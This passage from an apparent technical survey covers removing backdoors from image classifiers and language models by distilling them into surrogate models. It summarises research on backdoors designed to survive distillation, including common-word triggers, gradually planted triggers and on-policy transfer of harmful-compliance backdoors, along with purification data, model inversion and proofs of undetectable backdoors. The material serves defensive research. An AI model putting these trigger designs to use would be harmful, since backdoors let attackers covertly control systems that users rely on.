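A surrogate can match the suspect model only on inputs like those in the defender's data. Stanton and colleagues found that a student scored lower on every measure they used when noise images or unrelated photographs were added to its training data than when the data was augmented with ordinary cropping and flipping.

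*Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* compares several sources of clean images for removing backdoors from classifiers. "Seen" images come from the clean part of the suspect model's training set. "Reserved" images come from the same collection, but the model was not trained on them. The other sets contain images with altered brightness, images from generative models, and, for CIFAR-10, shrunken photographs from ImageNet. Each set is 5% the size of the original training set.

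The study covers seven attacks and seven defences. NAD is the only defence that uses distillation, and the others prune, fine-tune or otherwise edit the suspect model. The table gives results for plain fine-tuning on a BadNets-style backdoor in a CIFAR-10 model, with and without the study's proposed correction.

| Clean images | Accuracy | ASR | Accuracy, corrected | ASR, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
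| Reserved | 88.72% | 1.90% | 89.05% | 1.50% |
| Altered brightness | 88.23% | 1.57% | 88.56% | 1.47% |
| Synthetic | 86.19% | 3.23% | 87.60% | 1.72% |
| ImageNet | 76.42% | 1.67% | 85.06% | 1.14% |

The backdoor was easy to remove with any of these sets, but ImageNet photographs lowered accuracy by about 12 points more than reserved images did. Seen images preserved accuracy best across the defences but sometimes left more of the backdoor. For example, fine-tuning on them did poorly against Blended, and unseen images did better. The study's explanation is that unfamiliar images push the weights further from their backdoored starting values. That could help a surrogate that keeps some of the suspect's weights, but not one with entirely new weights, which has no backdoored starting point. Pang and colleagues also got mixed results with outside images, which is another reason not to count on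 this effect.

The proposed correction is Guided Input Calibration, the image transformation described earlier, which adjusts each image over 100 steps and changes no pixel value by more than 0.1. It recovers much of the lost accuracy but sometimes raises the ASR slightly. When a BadNets-style model was cleaned using FT-SAM, a variant of fine-tuning, and synthetic images for Tiny-ImageNet, calibration raised the accuracy after cleaning from 15.39% to 39.62%, which is still poor.

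A theorem in the study supports the correction for a two-class network. Suppose an altered image and some training image both give class 1 the probability $p$. If $M$ is the greatest length of any feature vector and $W$ holds the final layer's weights, the squared distance between their features is at most

$$4M^2 - \frac{4}{\|W\|^2}\left(\log\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^2$$

At $p=0.5$ the bound is $4M^2$, which any two feature vectors of that length satisfy. It becomes informative only when the model is close to its greatest possible confidence. The bound also doesn't require the training image to be clean, and a poisoned training set contains triggered images that the model confidently assigns to the attacker's class. The study reports experiments in which its altered images did not look like poisoned data, but the theorem doesn't imply this. The correction also needs true labels, which some defenders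 lack.

### Reconstructing images from the model

A defender without suitable images can try to recover some from the suspect model through model inversion. The simplest version adjusts the pixels of a random image until the model confidently assigns it to a chosen class, but the result usually looks like noise.

In *Turning a Curse into a Blessing*, Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2022) use a generator, a network that turns random numbers into realistic images, and search for numbers that produce an image of the chosen class. Realism alone did not make these images as effective as real ones. In one test on traffic signs, removing backdoors with generated images of almost perfect visual quality left an average attack success rate (ASR) more than ten times higher than using real clean images did.

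The FRED method therefore adds two requirements. The suspect model's loss on a reconstructed image should have almost no gradient with respect to the model's weights, as it does on most real training images. The model's output should also stay stable when the image changes slightly. An existing defence based on trigger reconstruction then used the images.

The table averages their published results for eight attacks on traffic-sign models, which began with about 97% accuracy and an ASR of almost 100%.

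| Images given to the defence | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Real clean images | 96.6% | 4.5% |
| FRED | 93.0% | 7.1% |
| Earlier generator-based inversion | 88.1% | 21.9% |
| Noise-like inversion | 62.8% | 25.9% |
| Another traffic-sign collection | 63.2% | 32.0% |

FRED worked nearly as well as real images on average, but it left an attack success rate of 22% for a blended trigger, compared with 8% for real images. It is also not entirely data-free, because its generator needs related images to learn from.

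A reconstructed image might contain the trigger if it was optimised to look like the attacker's class to a backdoored model. Chen and colleagues trained a detector for the triggers they had planted and found none in the reconstructed images. When they put a trigger in half of the generator's own training images, the detector flagged only 2% of reconstructions. They also argue mathematically that a generator trained properly on clean images cannot produce triggered ones. That argument assumes the generator's training reaches an ideal equilibrium, and it gives little assurance if the trigger is something that ordinary photographs already contain.

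They tested these images only with defences that repair the suspect model. Training a surrogate on the images is a natural extension, but their results don't show how accurate that surrogate would be.

### Losing rare skills

Suppose a suspect language model answers well in Welsh, and one in every 1,000 prompts it receives is in Welsh. The defender collects 2,500 ordinary prompts at random. The chance that none of them is in Welsh is

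$$\left(1-\frac{1}{1000}\right)^{2500} \approx 0.082$$

or about 8%. The chance of at most one Welsh prompt is about 29%. To bring the chance of missing Welsh altogether below 1%, the defender would need about 4,600 prompts. For a skill that only one prompt in 10,000 requires, a sample of 2,500 misses it 78% of the time.

If the sample doesn't cover a skill, such as answering in Welsh, the surrogate may lose that skill along with the backdoor, as in the earlier tax-law example. A surrogate built from a public relative of the suspect will then answer in Welsh only as well as the relative does. One that keeps many of the suspect's weights is more likely to retain the skill, but also more likely to retain the backdoor.

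Ordinary testing would probably miss the loss. A random test set of 10,000 prompts contains about ten in Welsh, so failing all of them lowers accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. That is less than the sampling error, which is about 0.3 points for a model that is 92% accurate. The defender has to list the skills that matter and test each one separately, with enough examples to detect a loss.

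Wang (2026) argues in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* that a distilled student that keeps its teacher's benchmark score may still lose rare skills, reliable confidence, or the ability to tell when it should not answer. Wang cites tests on distilled code models that found behavioural discrepancies of up to 62%, which accuracy scores had not revealed. Wang also accepts that some differences from the teacher are improvements, and removing a backdoor is one of them.

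### Low ASR without useful answers

A badly damaged network can have a low ASR. In one of Chen and colleagues' comparisons, a pruning method reduced the ASR to 2% but left clean accuracy at 18%. Measuring clean accuracy reveals that failure, but not one that occurs only on triggered inputs. In the earlier example with 900 triggered images, the cleaned model labelled 27 of them "dog". If it labelled the other 873 "cat", the ASR would be 3%, even though the trigger would still control nearly every answer.

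The problem is worse for written answers. In 2026, a researcher backdoored Llama-2-7B-Chat to respond to a trigger with a fixed refusal sentence, then tried an existing method that subtracts a vector from the model's activations. The method cut the attack success rate by about 95% when only that exact sentence counted as a success. But at the layer with the lowest attack success rate, about 70% of the answers were slightly reworded versions of the refusal.

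The researcher then had another language model grade the answers for quality. At the best layer, the repaired model answered 30% of triggered prompts well, compared with about 66% expected without the backdoor, so the repair recovered less than half of the lost usefulness. Choosing the layer with the lowest ASR instead would have produced about a tenth as many good answers. The automatic grades were imperfect, but on a sample of 280 answers they were about as accurate as the researcher's own. Unlike surrogate training, this method requires triggered inputs, but a low ASR doesn't guarantee good answers with any kind of removal.

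Wang proposes that researchers publish a short "Distillation Loss Statement" covering the student's intended use, what it lost, what nobody measured, and why the losses are acceptable. Applied to backdoor removal, an evaluation should report:

- clean accuracy and top-1 agreement with the suspect model, alongside the agreement of a control student from a different teacher;
- the average KL divergence on clean inputs, and its value on the worst 1% of them;
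- a separate score for each important skill, with the number of test inputs behind it;
- the ASR, the rule for recognising the attacker's answer, and the same figure for a model that never had the backdoor;
- the share of triggered inputs that receive a correct or useful answer, compared with the same inputs without the trigger;
- the source of the clean inputs, and how the results change with inputs from another source;
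- for a substitute module, the activation error and the KL divergence of the whole network after insertion;
- the variation between repeated runs.

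## When the backdoor passes into the surrogate

A defender can choose a surrogate's starting weights, but can only assume that the clean inputs do not activate the backdoor and that the surrogate will not learn the backdoor by generalising from them. An attacker who expects people to distil a model can design a backdoor for which one of these assumptions fails. Most researchers who have built such backdoors designed them for ordinary distillation, in which an unsuspecting user wants a smaller copy of a model. Their results also apply to surrogates, because a defender trains a surrogate in much the same way.

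### Triggers that occur in the clean data

Lee and colleagues looked for a visual feature that many ImageNet photographs already share. They changed the labels of photographs with that feature to the attacker's class, without changing any pixels. At test time, they imposed the same feature on other images. In one version of the backdoor, the feature is the appearance of a small patch in a fixed place, and they relabelled 5% of the training photographs. In the other, it is the coarse pattern of light and colour across the whole image, and they relabelled 3%.

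This trigger appears repeatedly in the ordinary photographs used to train a student, and each time the teacher outputs the attacker's class. In MEDIC's adaptive attacks, by contrast, the defender's images presumably did not contain the complete trigger. The table shows how much of the backdoor passed to each student, and its last column gives the accuracy of the same student design without the attack.

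| Teacher and student | ASR, patch | ASR, whole image | Accuracy, patch | Accuracy, whole image | Accuracy, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to ResNet-18 | 96.23% | 96.65% | 68.52% | 70.08% | 70.50% |
| ResNet-18 to a half-width copy | 94.83% | 98.96% | 59.43% | 60.61% | 61.89% |
| ResNet-50 to EfficientNetV2-B0 | 89.89% | 84.64% | 74.61% | 76.73% | 76.69% |
| ResNet-50 to DeiT-Tiny | 88.42% | 96.19% | 72.48% | 74.16% | 74.18% |

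The paper's abstract reports a surviving ASR above 96%, but this holds for only four of these eight students. Even so, using a different architecture gave little protection. The whole-image trigger worked almost every time on DeiT-Tiny, a transformer that could not have inherited a ResNet's weights. Clean accuracy was also little help in detecting that version of the backdoor.

Changing the images did not help. With COCO, a public collection of photographs of everyday scenes, both triggers worked on every test image. With computer-generated images, one trigger worked on 95% of test images and the other on all of them, although the students were only about 15% accurate. A feature common enough to be found in ImageNet is probably common in most other collections too.

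Lee and colleagues reduced the ASR to zero by distilling on 50 ImageNet classes that did not include the attacker's class. Accuracy stayed above 88%. They say this worked because leaving out that class removed the clean examples that carried the backdoor. That explanation is doubtful, because photographs from other classes can also have the feature, and COCO is not organised by ImageNet class. If the student had no output for the missing class, it could not have predicted the attacker's class, whatever it had learned. In any case, a defender does not know which class to leave out, and the surrogate would not recognise that class.

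Relying more on true labels helped against the patch version of the backdoor. The students' loss gave 70% of the weight to matching the teacher and 30% to matching the labels. When Lee and colleagues weighted the two equally for the half-width student, the ASR of the patch version fell from 94.83% to 52.51%, but that of the whole-image version fell only to 94.82%. Accuracy rose by more than a point in both cases. However, these students had labels for all of ImageNet, and a defender with only a few thousand images would lose accuracy by relying less on the suspect model.

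The defender could also try to repair the suspect model before distilling it. On the ResNet-50 teacher, Channel Lipschitzness Pruning, which removes neurons with unusually large weights, eliminated the patch version of the backdoor. None of the five repair methods tested brought the attack success rate of the whole-image version below 99.8%.

### Triggers made of common words

Language models show the same contrast between rare and common triggers. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* reports tests on six existing backdoored versions of the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, each of which answers harmful requests when the prompt contains its trigger. The team distilled each one into a clean copy of the model, using prompts from Alpaca, a public set of instructions. The teachers answered between 10.3% and 93.3% of triggered harmful requests, and the students answered between 0.7% and 5.7%.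 Five of the teachers had weak backdoors, with an ASR of 37% or less, so there was little to transfer. But the ASR of the strongest backdoor also fell, from 93.3% to 2.0%.

The team then built triggers from three words that are each common in the expected training prompts but rarely occur together. For Alpaca, each word appeared in between 3,792 and 5,425 prompts, and all three appeared together in 128. Each word alone shifts the teacher's output probabilities slightly towards the attacker's behaviour, usually without changing the teacher's answer. A student that matches those probabilities learns each word's shift, and the shifts add up when all three words are present.

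With Llama-3.1-8B as the teacher and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B as the student, the student answered 23.9% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and 1.9% of those that didn't. A second backdoor made the teacher reply in French, and the student replied in French to 62.8% of prompts with the trigger and 1.9% of prompts without it. The teachers' attack success rates were 99.0% for the first backdoor and 92.1% for the second.

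The attacker doesn't need to guess exactly which prompts the user will choose. When the team chose the trigger words from Alpaca but distilled on programming prompts, the student still replied in French to 50.2% of triggered prompts. The figure was 13.4% when they distilled on real chatbot conversations and 10.6% when they used mathematics problems. The backdoor for harmful requests transferred less well, with an ASR of 7.8% on the conversations and 8.9% on the programming prompts. Students of a clean teacher answered about 9% of harmful requests without any trigger, so these two students were no more harmful than ordinary ones.

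Filtering the training prompts would work if the defender knew the trigger words. The team removed every Alpaca prompt that contained any of the three trigger words, and the backdoor grew stronger as they gradually put the prompts back. Most of the effect came from prompts with just one of the words, which vastly outnumber those with all three. But a defender who does not know the trigger would have to filter out common words in general, which would leave very little ordinary text.

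Using a student from a different model family did not stop the French backdoor from transferring either. A Mistral 7B student distilled from a Llama 2 teacher replied in French to 68.6% of triggered prompts, slightly more than the 62.8% for a Llama 2 student. The trigger no longer controlled whether the Mistral student answered harmful requests, but the model had become less safe, answering about 21% of them with or without the trigger.

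Cutting the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value had mixed effects. It lowered the share of French replies from 64.0% to 28.1%, and the student's score on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, stayed at 61%. For harmful requests, it raised the attack success rate from 23.9% to 39.9%, and the student answered 31.6% of requests even without the trigger. The team tested these settings to see how robust the attack was and left defences to future work.

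### Backdoors tied to ordinary features

A backdoor can pass into a student trained without the trigger, provided that planting the backdoor slightly changed how the teacher responds to clean images. Wang and Zhao (2025), in *BackWeak*, argue that this transfer depends heavily on how the attacker plants the backdoor. They fine-tuned a clean CIFAR-10 classifier on triggered images, either abruptly or gradually. The trigger worked almost every time in both teachers. In students distilled on clean images, it worked about 4% of the time after abrupt planting and 97% to 99% after gradual planting.

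Wang and Zhao suppose that abrupt training builds a separate shortcut for the trigger and leaves clean outputs almost unchanged, while gradual training ties the trigger to features the network uses for its normal task. The student would need those features to match the teacher on clean images, so it would also learn their connection to the attacker's class. The teachers' clean accuracy was 91.2% after abrupt planting and 87.2% after gradual planting. This fits the explanation, but it shows only that gradual planting disturbed the normal task more.

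The trigger was a very faint pattern that Wang and Zhao call "weak", meaning that it raises the share of images a clean model assigns to the attacker's class by no more than about 10 percentage points. A plain white square, much like the BadNets trigger, also survived in the students when planted gradually, with an ASR between 75% and 91%, but in the ImageNet experiments of Lee and colleagues, a BadNets-style trigger disappeared after distillation. A defender therefore cannot judge from a trigger's appearance whether its backdoor will transfer.

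These attacks worked against three student architectures, all different from the teacher's. The attacker and the user had separate halves of the training data, and in ordinary distillation half the students' loss came from true labels. On CIFAR-10, students that matched only the teacher's outputs had almost the same ASR as students that matched its internal activations. On ImageNet-50, a set of 50 ImageNet classes, the students that matched only outputs had a lower mean ASR (75.7% against 95.8%) and higher accuracy (75.3% against 66.7%).

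If small shifts in the teacher's probabilities carry the backdoor, then training the surrogate only on the teacher's top predicted class for each image should weaken the transfer. Pang and colleagues' comparison of hard and soft labels gives this some support. Hard labels lowered the remaining ASR for the warping trigger and reduced accuracy by about a point. But the backdoors they tested were not designed to survive distillation.

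Wang and Zhao also argue that some earlier backdoors only appeared to survive distillation. They re-implemented an earlier method, ADBA, whose code is not public, and applied its trigger to CIFAR-10 models that had never had a backdoor. The trigger produced the attacker's answer 85% to 97% of the time. Such a trigger is a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern that fools ordinary networks on most images. Almost any network trained for the task would respond to it, so the student's response is not evidence that the student inherited anything from its teacher.

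Weakening ADBA's trigger until it no longer affected clean models reduced its attack success rate (ASR) in one student from 91.6% to 6.7%. Similarly, in a simplified version of another method, SCAR, the ASR in the students passed 50% only when the trigger was strong enough to fool a clean model most of the time.

The argument is weaker on ImageNet-50, where ADBA's trigger fooled clean models only about 1% of the time but still reached an ASR of 54% to 96% in students. Those students were badly damaged, with accuracy between 14% and 54%. Wang and Zhao used their own versions of both methods, so the originals might behave differently. The distinction matters to a defender because no surrogate can remove a weakness that clean networks share.

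### Shared starting weights

According to Mansurov and colleagues' summary of *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025), a student model acquired its teacher's behavioural traits by training on number sequences the teacher had written, even when the data was filtered, but only if the two shared a base model. One later explanation attributes the effect to a small set of tokens on which the outputs diverge, and another to a single direction that the student acquires in its activations.

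Mansurov and colleagues tested whether their refusal backdoors pass in the same way. They used 3,000 number sequences as well as the everyday questions described earlier, and again compared learning from written text with matching probabilities. Some students started from the same base model as the teacher and others from a smaller related model. The table shows the share of triggered prompts that the students refused after matching probabilities, averaged over four triggers.

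| Student | Same base model as teacher | Trained on number sequences | Trained on everyday questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Yes | 9.8% | 28.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | No | 7.0% | 10.9% |
| Gemma-4B | Yes | 15.9% | 54.3% |
| Gemma-2B | No | 7.0% | 30.8% |

The students that shared the teacher's base model acquired more of the backdoor, but the others acquired some of it too. Every student with a different base was also smaller, so we cannot separate the effect of shared weights from the effect of size. The French-speaking Mistral student shows that a backdoor can transfer well without a shared base model when the trigger's words occur in the training prompts.

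The choice of trigger also mattered. For Gemma-4B, a trigger made of common words reached 85.5% after training on everyday questions but only 2.0% after training on number sequences. One of the numeric triggers reached 35.0% after training on number sequences. These results are consistent with triggers transferring better when the training data resembles them, but the pattern did not hold clearly for Qwen.

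Students trained on written text again picked up almost none of the backdoor. Across both kinds of data, they refused 1.72% of triggered prompts on average, compared with 20.47% for students that matched probabilities and 2.19% for the models before distillation. A slight tendency to refuse shows up in the probabilities but not in a written answer.

Knowledge did pass through written number sequences. Mansurov and colleagues trained a teacher on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. A Qwen3-0.6B student trained only on this teacher's number sequences rose from 50.0% to 56.3% on separate test questions, while a student of an ordinary teacher fell to 47.4%. The evidence from GPQA, a harder science test, is weaker. The student of a teacher trained on GPQA gained 3.5 points, but the student of an ordinary teacher also gained 2.0. Their explanation is that knowledge affects the teacher's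 outputs almost everywhere, while a backdoor affects them mainly when the trigger is present.

As on GPQA, the defender loses little accuracy on ARC-Challenge by using written answers instead of probabilities. Students trained on everyday questions averaged 75.9% when they learned from written answers and 75.2% when they learned from probabilities.

Reworded refusals can hide this kind of transfer too. When Mansurov and colleagues counted only the exact refusal sentence the teachers had learned, every student scored 0%, including the one that refused 85.5% of triggered prompts.

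### When the student writes the training text

Language-model developers increasingly use on-policy distillation, in which the student writes an answer and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each next token along the way. This lets the teacher correct mistakes that the student actually makes. With $s$ for the student, $t$ for the teacher, $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for the student's answer, the loss is

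$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim p^{s}}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{k}\text{KL}\Big(p^{s}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\Big\|\,p^{t}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\Big)\right]$$

Here $y_{<k}$ is the part of the answer before position $k$. The student and teacher are swapped relative to the earlier distillation loss, so this loss most heavily penalises the student for giving high probability to tokens to which the teacher gives low probability.

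In *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared this method with three others, using Llama-3.2-3B as both teacher and student. The backdoor makes the model comply with harmful requests. The training inputs were not purely clean, since 2% of the prompts contained the trigger, but the students never received a harmful answer from outside.

| Method | ASR | Harmful answers without the trigger |
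|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | 89.2% | 15.8% |
| Matching probabilities on fixed answers | 61.7% | 8.3% |
| Learning from the teacher's written answers | 56.7% | 6.7% |
| Fixed answers with the on-policy loss | 53.3% | 16.7% |

The last row shows that the change of loss does not explain the higher ASR, so the likely cause is the student's own writing. The 56.7% for written answers also limits how far the results of Mansurov and colleagues apply. Written answers kept the backdoor out of their students, but the training prompts were not chosen to set it off. If some prompts contain the trigger, the attacker's behaviour appears in the teacher's written answers.

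When only 0.5% of the prompts contained the trigger, about 50 in 10,000, the ASR was still between 31.7% and 71.7% across four pairs of models. The triggers were uncommon words placed naturally in a sentence. Prompts that a defender collects independently would seldom contain a particular uncommon word that often, but Fu and colleagues assume that the user may take prompts from the model's publisher. Using prompts from elsewhere is therefore an easy precaution, though it protects less against a trigger that users often mention.

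Filtering out the student's harmful answers did not stop the transfer. To see why, let $q_T(v)$ be the teacher's probability for token $v$ when the prompt contains the trigger, and $q_C(v)$ its probability when it does not. Fu and colleagues measure the trigger's influence on each token by

$$\delta(v)=\log\frac{q_T(v)}{q_C(v)}$$

Training on the triggered prompt, compared with the clean one, pushes up the tokens whose $\delta$ is above the student's average. Suppose the teacher begins its reply with "Sorry" 98% of the time and "Sure" 2% of the time without the trigger, and 10% and 90% with it. Then $\delta$ is about $-2.3$ for "Sorry" and $3.8$ for "Sure". The student receives this signal even if it writes "Sorry" and goes on to refuse, because the loss compares the probabilities of every possible token. When the researchers gave the teacher the same averaged predictions for both versions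 of a prompt, the backdoor almost stopped transferring.

They built a defence on this finding. It replaces uncommon words in each prompt with synonyms to make a second version. If the teacher's predictions for the two versions differ by more than a threshold, the student learns from the predictions for the rewritten prompt. At the recommended threshold of 0.0025, the ASR fell from 89.2% to 15.0%. The best of four existing defences left it at 30.8%.

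The threshold also controls how much the student loses. The table includes scores on MMLU and on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

| Threshold | ASR | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7% | 53.2% | 55.7% |
| 0.0025 | 15.0% | 59.8% | 71.3% |
| 0.005 | 24.2% | 61.7% | 73.1% |
| 0.01 | 31.7% | 62.8% | 75.0% |
| 0.02 | 40.0% | 64.3% | 78.1% |

The comparison has no undefended student, so the defense's full effect on performance is unknown. Moving from the loosest threshold to the recommended one lowers the MMLU score by about four points and the IFEval score by about seven. A defender without the trigger could measure those losses but not the fall in ASR, as with MEDIC's $\tau$.

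The defence also assumes that the trigger is an uncommon word with a harmless synonym. It would skip the common words used as triggers in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*. If the trigger were a user's distress, rewriting the prompt without changing its meaning would preserve the trigger.

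## What can be proved about removal through a surrogate

A defender without the trigger cannot measure whether a surrogate still contains the backdoor, so a proof that it doesn't would be valuable. Theorists have proved that no practical test can detect some backdoors, but also that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor anyway, under assumptions that trained deep networks are not known to meet.

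### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model does well on the bank's test data, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few unimportant digits of the requested amount. They show that the bank may have no way to find out, because any reasonably fast test that did noticeably better than guessing would also solve a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

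What they prove depends on what the tester can see:

| Suspect model | What the tester can see | What must be hard |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Only its answers to queries (black-box access) | Forging a digital signature |
| Random Fourier features, which pass the input through fixed random waves and train only what follows | All weights and the training data (white-box access) | A problem about lattices |
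| A network with one hidden layer of random neurons | All weights and the training data (white-box access) | Finding a sparse pattern hidden in noise |

A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. In the black-box construction, the attacker adds a checker that changes the model's answer when part of the input is a valid signature. Someone without the key cannot feasibly find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ.

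That is bad for detection but good for some surrogates. Suppose a surrogate starts from its own random weights and learns only from the suspect's answers to inputs the attacker did not supply. Training it is an efficient way of querying the suspect, so the training will almost certainly never use an input on which the two models differ. The earlier argument that clean inputs carry no signal about a dormant backdoor therefore applies.

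The argument does not cover a surrogate that keeps some of the suspect network's weights, because the checker may be in those weights. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that a signature-based backdoor can survive further training by gradient descent, so fine-tuning is not guaranteed to remove it.

In the two white-box constructions, the attacker runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Even a tester who inspects every weight cannot tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one. A surrogate trained with fresh random numbers would not directly inherit the tampered ones, but that alone doesn't prove it behaves correctly on triggered inputs.

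### Removal without detection

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) uses handwashing, an analogy it credits to Or Zamir, to explain how a defender might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. People wash their hands without testing them for germs. Washing removes any germs that are there and does no harm if there are none.

A mitigator is a procedure that removes a backdoor. A global mitigator produces a complete new model, as surrogate training does. A local mitigator takes one input and returns one corrected answer, so the defender has to keep the suspect model and run the procedure again for every input.

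Both kinds must meet the same standard of security. For any suspect model that is accurate enough on average, the result must be essentially the same as a model drawn from a fixed set of clean models that does not depend on the suspect. The mitigator may still make mistakes, as an honestly trained model would, but the attacker cannot choose which inputs cause them. The procedure must also require fewer resources than training a new model, since otherwise the defender could discard the suspect and train one.

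The defender can check the suspect network's average accuracy on a modest number of correctly labelled examples. The defender has to take on trust that the true function, the rule that gives the right answer for each input, has a known kind of structure. The proofs also require inputs to be spread uniformly over the space of possible inputs.

### Correcting one answer at a time

The idea behind local mitigation goes back to work on self-correcting programs around 1990. It is easiest to see for a linear function over a finite field, where arithmetic wraps around at a prime number. Such a function satisfies $f(x+r) = f(x) + f(r)$, so

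$$f(x) = f(x+r) - f(r)$$

for every $r$. To find $f(x)$, the defender draws $r$ at random, asks the suspect for its answers at $x+r$ and $r$, and subtracts. The suspect never has to answer at $x$ itself.

Suppose $f(x) = 3x$ modulo 101, and the suspect is correct everywhere except at $x = 40$, where a backdoor makes it return 0 instead of 19. It is then wrong on one input in 101, or about 1%. If the defender draws $r = 70$, then $x + r$ is 110, which wraps around to 9. The suspect returns 27 at 9 and 8 at 70, and the difference is 19, the right answer. The trial goes wrong only if the defender draws 40 or 0, because either draw means querying the suspect at 40.

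In general, if the suspect is wrong on 1% of inputs, each of the two queries has a 1% chance of hitting a wrong answer, so one trial errs at most 2% of the time. The defender can run three independent trials and take the majority answer. This fails only if at least two trials fail, which has a probability of at most

$$3(0.02)^2(0.98) + (0.02)^3 \approx 0.0012,$$

or about 0.12%. More trials reduce it further.

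The attacker may know the method and choose both $x$ and the 1% of inputs on which the suspect is wrong. Neither choice helps, because the defender draws $r$ afterwards. For any fixed $x$, adding a uniformly random $r$ makes the query $x + r$ uniformly random. To succeed, the attacker would have to corrupt a large share of all answers, which the defender would notice in an ordinary accuracy test.

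The defender's choice of query points matters. In randomised smoothing, a defence that Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues analyse, the defender adds noise to the input $x$ and combines the suspect network's outputs at nearby points. This works only if the defender knows roughly how far the attacker will move an input. An attacker can defeat it by corrupting the whole neighbourhood of $x$, which hardly changes the network's average accuracy.

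Inputs in practice are rarely elements of a finite field, so Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues adapted the method to real numbers. If $x$ and $r$ are points in a bounded region, $x - r$ may lie outside it, and its distribution depends on the attacker's choice of $x$. They instead draw two random points on a line through $x$ so that each point on its own is uniformly distributed over the region. The graph of a linear function along that line is straight, so the answers at the two points determine the value at $x$. The defender repeats this and takes the median of the results.

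For a function of $n$ variables, learning it from scratch takes on the order of $n$ labelled examples. The local mitigator needs no labelled examples, and its number of queries does not grow with $n$. But it magnifies small errors, because nearly all the volume of a ball with many dimensions is close to the surface. With 1,000 dimensions and $x$ at the centre, the two random points are both almost a full radius away, and their distances from $x$ differ by only about a thousandth of the radius. Extending the line back to the centre therefore magnifies any error about a thousandfold. In the basic theorem, the suspect model's outputs must be $20n$ times more precise than the corrected ones, or 20,000 times for 1,000 variables. A refinement that uses some correctly labelled examples reduces this growth somewhat and stops the attacker from pushing the average output up or down.

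The same approach works for polynomials of degree $d$, using $d+1$ points on the line instead of two, but it loses far more precision. With the constants in the proof, correcting a quadratic function of 1,000 variables would require a suspect about 400 billion times more precise than the corrected function. Better analysis could reduce the constants, but the paper shows that some growth of this kind is unavoidable in a closely related setting.

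### Building a new model

Only one of the constructions in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* yields a complete new model. It applies to functions of $n$ inputs that each take the value $+1$ or $-1$. Any such function is a weighted sum of parities, where a parity is the product of some chosen subset of the inputs. For example, the majority vote of three inputs is

$$\text{maj}(x_1,x_2,x_3) = \tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2 + \tfrac12 x_3 - \tfrac12 x_1x_2x_3.$$

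A function is Fourier-heavy with threshold $\tau$ if every weight is either zero or at least $\tau$ in size. Majority vote qualifies with $\tau = \tfrac12$.

The global mitigator works in three steps:

1. Query the suspect on chosen inputs, using a standard procedure called the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, to find which parities have large weights.
2. Discard the suspect's values for those weights, and estimate new ones from correctly labelled examples.
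3. Add up the weighted parities to form the new model.

The suspect contributes only the list of parities, and the attacker can't change that list. A backdoor that alters a share $\varepsilon$ of the answers moves each weight by at most $2\varepsilon$. For the majority vote, the theorem applies to suspects that are wrong on up to about 0.17% of inputs, which moves each weight by no more than 0.0035. A weight of $\tfrac12$ stays large and a weight of zero stays close to zero, so every sufficiently accurate suspect gives the same list, and the new model is almost independent of which suspect the defender received.

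Unlike in ordinary surrogate training, where the suspect network's answers determine the whole fit, the defender here uses those answers only to decide what to examine and relies on true labels for the rest.

Mitigation can be much faster than learning the function from random examples. For instance, the mitigator runs in polynomial time on functions that are sums of parities of at most $\log_2 n$ input variables each. The known way to learn these functions from random examples takes time that grows faster than any fixed power of $n$, and researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method exists. However, the general theorem applies only if the suspect is very accurate. With 1,024 input variables, the threshold $\tau$ is 2/1,024, and the suspect may be wrong on at most about one input in 38 million.

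Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that if the true function has no structure, querying the suspect network is barely more useful than collecting labelled examples, because each query reveals the answer for only one input. They also use an earlier theorem to show that, for some distributions of inputs, any mitigator of this kind needs at least as many resources as learning does. These limits apply to defenders who only query the suspect network, and the paper leaves open whether access to the weights would help.

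### Learning as a test for triggered inputs

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, use learned copies of the suspect to recognise a triggered input when it arrives. They describe this as a game about functions with yes-or-no answers:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$.
2. Chance draws the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
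3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ that gives the wrong answer at $x^*$ and differs from $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with an ordinary random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$, and must tell which.

The trigger here is a single input. The defender sees the full description of the function but has no answers from any trusted source.

The defence trains a copy of the suspect model on random inputs labelled by the suspect, then compares the two models' answers on the input being checked. It repeats this with fresh samples and flags the input if most copies disagree with the suspect. Each sample must be large enough for the copy to learn the function, but small enough that it probably misses the few inputs where the attacker changed the answer. If those make up at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs, the proof uses about $1/(5\varepsilon)$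 examples per sample, so each sample has at most about a one-in-five chance of including one. The majority vote compensates for the copies whose samples do.

How well this works depends on how flexible the class of functions is, as measured by its VC dimension $d$. This is the size of the largest set of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of answers. With unlimited computing time, the best achievable chance of failure is proportional to $d\varepsilon$. For example, if $d$ is 10 and the backdoor changes one input in 100,000, each copy learns from about 20,000 examples and errs on at most 0.05% of ordinary inputs. With enough votes, the whole defence then fails about 0.15% of the time.

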